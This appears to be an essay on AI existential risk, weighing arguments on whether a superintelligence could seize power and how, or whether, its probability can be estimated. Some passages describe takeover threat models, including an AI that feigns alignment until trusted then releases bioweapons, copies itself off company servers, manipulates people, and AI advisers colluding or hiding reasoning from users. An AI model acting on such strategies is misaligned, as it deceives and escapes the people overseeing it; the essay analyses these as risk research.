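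The better answer is that an AI might not need to get past many checks, because people would already have put it in charge. *What if superintelligence is just weak* describes a hypothetical world in which AI systems run armies, laboratories, the media and a billion robots, with some human oversight, and compares this to keeping a tiger cub that is harmless now but will not be in a year. Ball himself imagines a future version of Anthropic's Claude so embedded in American infrastructure and organisations that people could hardly picture life without it. He raises this as a difficulty for alignment, but it also undermines much of his own argument, because an AI in that position would have capital, inside knowledge and the authority to approve things.

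In the best-known takeover story, *AI 2027*, the AI gets nearly all of its power from people who hand it over because the AI is useful. The AI Futures Project published the scenario in April 2025, and the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes one of its two endings as an example of what he finds hard to believe. In this lurid ending, a superintelligent AI waits until people think that alignment has been solved, and presides over cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. Then, in 2030, it releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. A reader of Ball's essay likewise observes that the plot needs ordinary politics, factories and bioweapons, but no miraculous foresight.

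An AI that waited for people to hand over power would give them years to notice something wrong or decide to hand over less. So this reply defends the possibility of a takeover but gives up the claim that it would be sudden. A commenter on *What if superintelligence is just weak* says that people who expect a slow process are much more relaxed about continuing to develop AI, because they think there will be time to work things out.

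### Rivals that also predict and steer

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's hostile review of their book, points out that markets meet this definition, because they predict shortages through prices and steer resources to where people value them most. Nobody designed markets or fully understands them, and they have brought prosperity rather than catastrophe. A superintelligence would share the world with markets, societies and ecosystems, all of which respond to whatever it does. The review concludes that a superintelligence would be playing a game against many others under deep uncertainty, instead of solving a problem on its own.

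This is a useful correction to the picture of a lone optimiser facing a passive world. If an AI started buying up copper, the price would rise, mining companies would open new pits, and governments would ask who the buyer was. But the AI would still be able to buy the copper, because markets serve whoever has money. They constrain criminals and dictators but don't reliably stop them. Markets' good record may not carry over to AI systems either, because markets consist of people and can't do without them, which may not be true of AI systems.

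Ecosystems offer even less protection. Another commenter on the *LessWrong* reply points out that species have often driven others extinct without being vastly more intelligent. People wiped out the passenger pigeon, once among the most common birds in North America, with guns, nets and hardly any understanding of ecology. Yet they have failed for centuries to get rid of rats, which breed fast, live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. Humans are also widespread and eat many kinds of food, and unlike rats they can organise a defence. The pigeon therefore shows that one species can wipe out another without predicting how the ecosystem will respond, but it doesn't show that humans would be easy to wipe out.

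Someone else in that discussion objects that Ball's reasoning would also prove that humans could never cause human extinction. The objection goes too far, because humanity as a whole already has the capital, knowledge and authority that Ball says an AI would lack. His reasoning would apply to a small group of people, and small groups have found it very hard to kill on a large scale.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, raised a related objection in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025. He disputes the assumption that superior powers of calculation would give a machine unlimited power over the physical world. Some rationalist writing does assume something close to this. The reply is again that an AI would only need more power than its opponents.

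### Experiments take time

Ball's most important point may be that people rarely improve their models of the world just by thinking hard. They test ideas, in laboratories or by starting companies, and both take time and money. A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a share s of a project is thinking and the rest is waiting for results, then making the thinking k times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of

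1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

With k = 10,000, the figure that MIRI uses for a superintelligence's speed of thought, this gives:

| Share of the work that is thinking | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 99 times |

If an AI speeds up only the thinking, waiting for experiments soon takes up most of the remaining time, unless thinking was nearly all of the work to begin with. An AI could shorten the wait by choosing better experiments and by running many at once. Ball himself favours automated laboratories that could run thousands in parallel, though he wants them to help people make use of AI's predictions. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last, or when the process being studied is slow, like an illness that takes years to develop.

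The item-by-item reply tries to get round this with a thought experiment. An AI far more capable than any human sits in a data centre with much of humanity's recorded knowledge, while the rest of the world stands still. It runs 10,000 copies of itself at ten times human speed, which comes to about 274 years of thinking in a day. According to the reply, the AI would have discovered a great deal by the time the world started moving again, because many discoveries have come from connecting things already known in different fields. Larry Page based Google's ranking of web pages on the way academics cite one another, and Darwin arrived at natural selection after reading Malthus on population.

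But no experiments can run while the world is frozen, so the copies could rework existing knowledge for 274 years without making one new observation. That would hardly matter in mathematics, where AI made its most spectacular advances in 2026. However, most takeover stories rely on new kinds of machine or on biology, where it would matter a great deal.

An attacker can avoid some of the delays that experiments impose by using what already exists. *What if superintelligence is just weak* argues that engineering a bioweapon does not require rediscovering physics. One commenter there thinks that some feats, possibly including killing everybody with a disease, may be implausibly difficult even for a superintelligence, but that copying itself out of a company's computers and manipulating people clearly are not. That seems about right. The delays are a good reason to doubt a takeover that depends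 on inventing new technology in a few weeks, but they give little reason to doubt one that depends on hacking and persuasion.

### Does complexity defeat only the humans?

In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy Lee accuses the pessimists of inconsistency. Yudkowsky and Soares argue early in their book that nobody can reliably align an AI, because developers grow these systems instead of designing them and the results are too complicated to foresee. They compare this to evolution, where nobody who watched early peacocks could have predicted the tails, "no matter how clever". Yet they also guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA and design new forms of life for its own purposes. Lee agrees with them about alignment but asks why complexity wouldn't also hinder a superintelligence trying to design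 living things, since those are grown too.

Pessimists can't answer the peacock example, at least, by saying that a superintelligence would be much cleverer than the people who fail to align it, because the example is meant to hold "no matter how clever" one is. If some systems are beyond any amount of intelligence, an AI will face them too. Lee thinks battles, elections and living organisms are among these systems, and that intelligence can take anyone only so far before they have to try things out.

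A better reply is that aligning an AI is harder than doing enormous damage. An aligned system must have roughly the right goals and keep them in situations that nobody has tested. There are many ways to do enormous damage, and most of the details don't matter. Someone who releases a dangerous germ doesn't need to predict who will catch it from whom. By Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power, wrecking something usually takes fewer bits than making it work as intended.

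This reply is weaker when the AI needs to survive the damage it causes. An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips must still be running afterwards, and must keep power stations, mines and chip factories working without people, which is again a small target. The pessimists claim that humanity gets no second try, but an AI whose attack failed might not get one either. It would be acting for the first time, in a complicated world, against people who would switch it off if it went wrong.

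So Lee's objection works against stories in which an AI goes from an idea to a working technology without trial and error, then immediately uses it to win. It doesn't apply to an AI that tests its methods in the ordinary course of its job and corrects them when they fail. Developers also rely on trial and error to find and fix faults in their models, but neither the AI nor its developers can use it for the final step.

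Lee has other reasons for doubting a takeover. Chess players start with equal forces and can see the whole board, so a small difference in skill decides the game. A rogue AI would start with far less than any government, and wouldn't see most of what its opponents were doing. Lee also notes that Fermi and Turing helped win the Second World War without gaining political power, while Roosevelt and Churchill, who couldn't have done the physics, stayed in charge. But the physicists weren't trying to seize power, and there was only one of each. People could also consult their own AIs. Anyone can draw with the best chess program by running a copy of it, so Lee asks whether the best AI will be far more intelligent than humans advised by the second-best AI.

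*What if superintelligence is just weak* calls this defence weak, because the advisers might cooperate with the rogue or hide their reasoning from their users. The Hugging Face attack makes that worry more concrete, because hundreds of agents cooperated and those that left on ethical grounds did not stop it. Lee's defence also works only if the second-best AI is close behind the best. He expects rival companies to catch up within a few months, but how much happens in those months depends on how fast an AI can improve itself.

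### Could an AI improve itself quickly?

Good originally argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off a rapid series of improvements. Thorstad disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas become harder to find because researchers pick the easy ones first. Keeping the number of components on a chip doubling at a steady rate took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He adds that growth is limited by the slowest part of a process and by shortages of energy and materials. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Chess programs, for example, have gained roughly the same number of rating points from each doubling of their hardware.

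Whether an intelligence explosion stops as ideas get harder to find depends on how much harder they get. Suppose an AI's first doubling of ability takes a year, each doubling also doubles its research speed, and each doubling takes r times as much work as the one before. The second doubling then takes r/2 years, the third (r/2)² years, and so on.

| Extra work (r) | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | What happens |
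|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 months | 4 months | Ability grows without limit within 4 years |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | Steady doubling |
| 3 | 18 months | 5 years | Growth slows down |

No real process grows without limit, but the first row shows the kind of growth Good had in mind. The dividing line is r = 2, and Thorstad's figure for chips surprisingly falls on the explosive side. Chips doubled about 20 times over those four decades, so an 18-fold increase works out to about 16 per cent per doubling, which makes r roughly 1.16.

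That does not refute Thorstad, because it assumes that doubling the power of the chips would double the speed of research. His observation about chess is a reason to doubt this assumption. If each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount of ability, progress could be steady but would not explode. Software might improve faster than chips, or its progress might be limited by experiments that need more chips. The strength of these effects has to be measured, and armchair arguments on either side are not much use.

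People argued over the measurements throughout the autumn of 2026. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) took the sceptical side. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a filing, which Mowshowitz quotes, that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Soon afterwards, METR published a report on the acceleration of AI research (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #194*). A company has legal reasons to disclose possible risks in such a filing, and progress can be faster without continuing to accelerate. But the premise that AI can speed up AI research is no longer speculative.

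The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates beliefs about the direction of AI from beliefs about its speed and scale. Thorstad's arguments are about speed. If he is right, a single AI is less likely to get far ahead of all its rivals, and Lee's second-best AI offers better protection. But slow improvement would not by itself prevent AI from becoming able to disempower people, and Carlsmith's version of the argument never relied on an intelligence explosion. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, has come to doubt that discussions of AI safety should centre on the explosion.

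### Is intelligence one quantity?

Talk of doubling an AI's ability assumes that one can have twice as much intelligence, and Pinker has long objected to that assumption. In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined on the grounds that such debates are a spectator sport and a bad way to find the truth, and offered written arguments instead. Alexander (2026) answered them in October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker replied at much greater length in November.

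According to Pinker, people who fear superintelligence picture a single scale of power that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and ends in a machine that knows everything. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In an interview with Alex Arnold, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane also denies that there is such a scale.

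Alexander answers that he needs only an everyday comparison: GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human beings. He also thinks there is good evidence for a general factor of intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why IQ tests work, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, other primates and birds. Likewise, the AI models that translate best tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

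Pinker and Alexander had already taken opposite sides in a long argument in 2022 about whether making language models larger would cure their mistakes. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Pinker's side was more struck by GPT-3's blunders, such as failing to add one trophy to two, and Alexander's by its abilities. Alexander reports that Pinker guessed larger models would not overcome such failures, that GPT-4 did, and that an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about how fluids flow. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but he says there is no good argument that it will do so at the present level or just below the human level.

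On this, Alexander is plainly right, and Pinker's earlier guesses have held up poorly. But Alexander's evidence is mostly about how intelligent AI systems become as developers put more into them. How much power over the world each further gain in intelligence brings is a separate question, and those returns could diminish even while intelligence kept rising. Richard Hanania, in *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, had discussed diminishing returns of this kind with Pinker some years earlier. Given a general factor, an AI that improves at one skill will probably improve at others, but we can't infer from this how many elections or wars the improvement would win. Pinker's remark about observation and experiment concerns the power that intelligence brings, and a machine that solves Navier–Stokes does not refute it, because that problem needs no laboratory.

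According to Robbins (2026), *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the exchange, Pinker also argues in his November essay that AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people provide is insurance against catastrophe. Alexander expects people to hand over control. The dependence does protect people, but it may not last. The reader of Ball's essay who defended *AI 2027* agrees that a takeover is unlikely while AI systems can't do every job the economy needs, down to building the extraordinarily complicated machines that print advanced chips. Humans build those machines without being able to foresee the course of rivers, so the reader sees no reason why an AI would need godlike powers to do so. To answer this, Ball would have to say which of these jobs will always be too hard for AI.

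### Forecasting and persuasion

A takeover without new technology would rely most on two skills, predicting events and changing people's minds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that much of the remaining error in forecasts comes from chance, so good human forecasters are already close to the best that anyone can do.

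A common way to score forecasts shows why there might be such a limit. The penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event whose true probability is p, someone who forecasts q can expect a penalty of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose p is 0.7. A perfect forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21, a good one who says 0.6 expects 0.22, and someone who always says 0.5 expects 0.25. No forecaster can expect a penalty below 0.21 without new information about the event, so the perfect forecaster can expect to beat the good one by only 0.01.

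If chance sets the limit, AI systems that catch up with the best human teams should stay roughly level with them. If AI systems pull well ahead, that prediction is wrong. Even if they only stayed level, AI systems would have an advantage in quantity, because a team of people can't answer thousands of questions an hour.

The same reasoning is less convincing when applied to persuasion. Chance limits how well anyone can predict an election, but that is no reason to think skilled people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be.

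An AI with hostile plans might not need to influence the public. If it wanted more computing power or fewer restrictions, it could ask the few people whose agreement it needed and give them good reasons.

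## Can anyone give the probability of an AI catastrophe?

Researchers give probabilities for an AI catastrophe even though, unlike election forecasters, they have no earlier cases to learn from. Their estimates reached a wide public in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew more than 110 million views. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, lists some of the figures then in circulation. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated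 slowdown.

These figures are estimates for different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. The objection from Knightian uncertainty is more radical: none of the figures has a sound basis, and stating a number makes a guess look like a measurement.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. A fire insurer faces risk, because it can use records of thousands of houses to estimate how often they burn down. Someone launching a product unlike any before it faces uncertainty, because there are no such records. John Maynard Keynes, who published a treatise on probability in the same year, later wrote that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, but that about the price of copper in twenty years' time "we simply do not know".

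In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg used two urns to argue that people treat risk and uncertainty differently. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B holds 100 balls, all red or black, in a mix that nobody reveals. A player names a colour, draws one ball, and wins £100 if the colour matches. If p is the probability of drawing red from urn B, the bets have these expected values:

| Winning colour | Urn A | Urn B |
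|---|---|---|
| Red | £50 | £100 × p |
| Black | £50 | £100 × (1 − p) |

Many people would rather draw from urn A whichever colour wins. If they prefer A when red wins, they must think p is below 0.5. If they prefer A when black wins, they must think 1 − p is below 0.5, so p is above 0.5. Since p can't be both, either these people are making a mistake or a single probability does not describe what they believe about urn B.

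One way to get a number for urn B is to say that nothing favours either colour, so each has a probability of one half. This is harder for AI, because the answer depends on how one divides the possibilities. The chance of catastrophe is one half if the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but two thirds if they are "extinction", "permanent disempowerment" and "neither".

Uncertainty also comes in degrees. Someone may know that the probability of a disaster lies between 10 and 20 per cent but have no idea where in that range. This is bounded uncertainty, and the wider the bounds, the closer it comes to pure uncertainty, where the probability could be anything. Ignorance is worse still, because people cannot even list the possible outcomes.

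*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the possible harms from the most advanced AI have neither happened nor occurred to anyone. Regulators who assess a new drug, by contrast, don't know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to look for it. The paper still proposes a way to estimate the risks from AI, based on a method already used for terrorism. American insurers have to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Similarly, some teams would write equally detailed AI disasters, and separate teams of underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each would be. Repeating this would gradually identify harms that no one had imagined before.

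Either humanity permanently loses control of its future or it does not, so the possible outcomes are known even if nobody can list all the ways in which the loss could happen. But an estimate of the overall probability is harder to justify when some of those ways are unknown, and adding up the probabilities of the known scenarios would give too low a figure.

### No records, no theory, no proven forecasters

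Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) state the objection most thoroughly, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate the probability is from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers, who are called a reference class. People have proposed several reference classes for AI catastrophe, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that no reference class is perfect. No country had left the euro when Greece seemed at risk of doing so in 2015, yet the psychologist Philip Tetlock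 argued that forecasters could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is much less like any precedent than a Greek exit was.

Forecasters can also calculate a probability from a theory, as they do for asteroids. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size increases, and can estimate the size that would cause a global catastrophe. The unknowns in AI concern technical progress and politics, for which there is no comparable theory.

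That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which a sceptic might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at forecasting elections need not carry over to AI, and that a record is very weak evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who face events of every probability from 0 to 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so its forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high. They calculate that, under the squared-error penalty from the discussion of election forecasts, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would have the lower penalty.

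That number is so large largely because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough, but no one will answer that many either. The point therefore holds, but only for forecasts below about 1 per cent. If similar questions exist, someone who says 10 per cent when the truth is one in a million will have been badly wrong on them many times. Part of the dispute is whether an AI catastrophe is a rare event of that kind.

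Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and because some scoring rules penalise underestimates severely. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a cautious forecaster will choose the higher end of a plausible range.

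These are good reasons not to treat the average opinion of AI researchers as a measurement of the probability, but weaker reasons to think the probability is low, because a low estimate has no reference class or theory behind it either. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such estimates in public policy, where governments must justify burdensome restrictions to people who disagree, but not to forecasting as an academic exercise.

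### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper, think more data would not solve the problem. Despite their name, they often strongly oppose the rationalists around Yudkowsky. Popper held that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and criticise them, and he argued that nobody can predict its growth. If we could say today what scientists will discover in 2040, we would have discovered it already. The future of society depends on those discoveries, so nobody can predict that either. The physicist David Deutsch, the best-known living defender of this view, distinguishes predictions, which follow from good explanations, from "prophecy", which claims to know what is not yet knowable. On this view, a probability for AI catastrophe by 2100 is prophecy.

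Popper's argument correctly shows that we cannot predict the content of future discoveries, but it does not rule out predicting that discoveries will happen or what they will make possible. Engineers doubled the number of components on a chip at a steady rate for decades, and people who expected the doubling to continue were right without knowing how the next chip would work. The argument also applies equally to optimists, because if nobody can predict new knowledge, nobody can predict that researchers will learn to control a superintelligence in time.

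Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, uses a similar idea to dismiss the danger. Häggström (2026) transcribes the argument from a video in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*. Hattiangadi argues that many doom scenarios assume machines will soon build machines cleverer than us, but nobody can say exactly what operations they would have to carry out, because anyone who could would already have built such a machine. Hattiangadi concludes that the idea is "purely speculative" and that there is no rational basis for concern.

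Häggström replies that the argument would apply to every technology that does not yet exist, since nobody knows in detail how to build those either. If it were sound, economists would have no basis for predicting growth, which depends largely on new technology. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons. Häggström says that by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford's dismissal was justified and the warning to Roosevelt was not.

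This example is somewhat selective, because many machines that people confidently forecast never arrived. It shows that not knowing how to build something is poor evidence that nobody will build it soon, but it doesn't show that any particular machine is likely. Hattiangadi's argument is stronger against people who say that superhuman AI is likely by 2030, because they need to give a reason. But Hattiangadi is wrong to infer that it is unlikely from the lack of a basis for calling it likely, since under real Knightian uncertainty nobody is entitled to either claim.

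### The odds that people reveal

Most rationalists are Bayesians, who regard a probability as a degree of belief rather than an observed frequency. They think a person can assign a probability to any event, including one that can happen only once. The economist Milton Friedman took the same view and rejected Knight's distinction, writing that we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability.

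The main argument for giving a probability is that people have to act, and their actions imply odds. Suppose a company could pay £1 million to remove any chance of an accident that would cost it £100 million. If it cares only about expected cost and refuses to pay, it is behaving as if the chance were below 1 per cent. The company has to make this decision whether or not it states a probability. Bayesians therefore prefer to state the number, so that other people can examine it.

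They also point out that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone whose odds are inconsistent. Suppose one ticket pays £100 if AI causes a major disaster by 2035, and another pays £100 if it does not. Someone who sells the first for £20 and the second for £70 collects £90 but must pay out £100 whatever happens. To avoid a guaranteed loss, they must set prices that add up to £100, just as the two probabilities must add up to 1.

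But this only requires consistency. Prices of £1 and £99 are as safe as prices of £70 and £30, so we can't use the threat of exploitation to decide which forecaster to believe. Being able to state a probability doesn't make it reliable either. The philosopher Jon Elster observed that a political scientist could be made to give the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, and asked whether anybody would think of acting on the answer.

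The Bayesian argument defeats the strongest version of the objection, that such numbers are meaningless, because a person's odds describe how that person is prepared to act. But some odds are better founded than others, which is what Knight cared about, and the Bayesian argument doesn't make anyone's odds better founded.

### A range instead of a number

An imprecise credence is a degree of belief given as a range of probabilities. Someone might put the chance of the disaster in the example at between 1 and 20 per cent. They would buy the first ticket for £1 or less, sell it for £20 or more, and do neither at prices in between. Their range for the second ticket is 80 to 99 per cent. If they sell both tickets they receive at least £119, and if they buy both they pay at most £81, so nobody can trap them into a certain loss in this way.

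Probability ranges also make sense of the preference for urn A in Ellsberg's example. A person whose probability of drawing red from urn B ranges from 0 to 100 per cent can say only that the bet is worth between £0 and £100. They can then prefer urn A, where a bet on either colour is worth exactly £50, without contradicting themselves, though they need a rule for choosing between options whose values are ranges.

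In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga raised a difficulty. Offer someone two bets on the same event, one straight after the other:

| Bet | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| First | Lose £10 | Win £15 |
| Second | Win £15 | Lose £10 |
| Both | Win £5 | Win £5 |

The first bet is attractive only to someone who thinks the event has a probability below 60 per cent, and the second only to someone who thinks it is above 40 per cent, so any single probability makes at least one of them worth taking. A person whose range is 10 to 80 per cent may refuse both and miss the £5 that taking both would guarantee. The natural reply is that someone who knows both bets are coming can decide about them together, much as Thornley's agent avoids the money pump by remembering what it turned down. It is less clear what to say about someone who does not expect the second bet.

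Ranges can also be stubborn. Suppose new evidence is ten times as likely if a disaster is on its way as if it is not. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds at each end of the range by ten:

| Range before the evidence | Range after it |
|---|---|
| 1% to 20% | 9% to 71% |
| 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

A person who starts with complete uncertainty can never learn anything from such evidence, so a useful range has to exclude some possibilities from the start, which requires a judgement. Critics ask why someone who can't justify a probability of 5 per cent should be able to justify a range of 1 to 20 per cent.

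The ends of a range are only rough limits. Someone who says "1 to 20 per cent" claims that the evidence makes one in a million and 99 per cent both hard to defend, not that it separates 19 per cent from 21. For AI, a range seems a fairer report of what anyone knows than a single figure. Several philosophers and economists have developed the mathematics of such ranges, so it is still possible to reason about probability without precise figures.

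### Six estimates multiplied together

Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to calculate the risk. In 2021 he assigned a probability to each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, in brief | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning AI is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
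| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| They go on to disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and later raised it to more than 10 per cent. The calculation lets critics identify exactly which estimate they dispute. But each estimate is a personal judgement, and small changes to several of them can change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12 per cent, while lowering each by ten gives 1.8 per cent. Few people could say with confidence that their estimate for any of these premises is accurate to within ten points.

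*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation, looks more closely at what such uncertainty does to the result. Its method comes from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to happen, and that for each we think the probability is either 10 or 90 per cent but have no idea which. The average for each is 50 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives 12.5 per cent. The possible products look quite different:

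| Steps at 90% | How likely this combination is | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 73% |
| 2 | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

The average is still 12.5 per cent, but half of the combinations give a risk below 1 per cent. One low figure makes the product small, however high the others are.

For the essay, 42 people gave estimates for a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed human-level AI would be invented. Multiplying their average answers gave a risk of 18.7 per cent. The essay also reports 5,000 simulations, each of which could take its answer to each question from a different person. The risk was below 3 per cent in about half of the simulations and 50 per cent or more in about one in twenty.

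The essay's headline estimate is 1.6 per cent, the geometric mean of the simulations. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so a very small number lowers it a lot. For example, the geometric mean of 0.1 and 40 per cent is 2 per cent, while the ordinary average is about 20 per cent.

The ordinary average is the right one for most purposes. If a coin flip decides whether we live in a world with a 0.1 per cent risk or one with a 40 per cent risk, our chance of catastrophe is about 20 per cent. The essay reports that the ordinary average of its simulations is close to the Future Fund's estimate of 15 per cent, so it does not show that the risk is ten times lower than people thought. One figure can still hide a disagreement between people who expect almost no danger and people who expect a great deal, as the essay shows.

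Mixing different people's answers is also a problem because it treats the premises as unrelated. Someone who thinks AI is hard to align may, for the same reasons, think it is hard to stop. If, in the simplified case, half the people gave all three steps 10 per cent and the other half gave all three 90, the average risk would be 36.5 per cent instead of 12.5.

The survey is most useful for showing where the disagreement lies. Self-described experts answered much like the whole group on most premises, but were much more pessimistic about whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity (76 per cent against 57). That question roughly corresponds to premise 6, about decisive advantage.

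### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

If good judgement could settle the matter, the people to ask would be "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their figures, and the organisers rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy. These were the median answers about AI by the year 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years:

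| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |

Opinions varied widely within each group too. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Months of argument changed few minds. In a later study, worried experts and sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters, looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring their estimates closer. The worried experts started at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. The organisers expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

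Narayanan and Kapoor think the tournament supports their view. They read the participants' explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet to make its computers run faster. They also report that many disagreements in the later study came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on three standard tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

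| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress should now favour the experts by nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would give about 65 to 1, but this greatly overstates the evidence, because all four reflect fast progress in language models.

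The rest of the forecasting record does not support trusting the experts' 3 per cent over the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. Over all the settled questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The typical participant also did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Most importantly, the institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of the long-term risks. The experts' better record on AI is evidence about Carlsmith's first premise, that capable systems will arrive, but it is little evidence about whether those systems will seek power or whether people will lose control of them.

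The tournament is good evidence that a superforecaster's low estimate of AI risk has no special authority. If forecasters think the risk is low because advanced AI is far away, being surprised by AI progress weakens their case.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys reach more people than a tournament but give them less time to think. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about extinction and similar outcomes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered the question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, giving a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers used four wordings, and the median was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the fourth.

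A result that stays much the same when the question is reworded is a reliable measure of what researchers say when asked, but it doesn't show that they know the probability. Keynes observed that people who have no confidence in their own judgement fall back on what others think, and on this subject the others may be doing the same. The organisers of the 2022 tournament gave participants a list of seven earlier forecasts and surveys about AI, and four of the seven figures were exactly 5 per cent.

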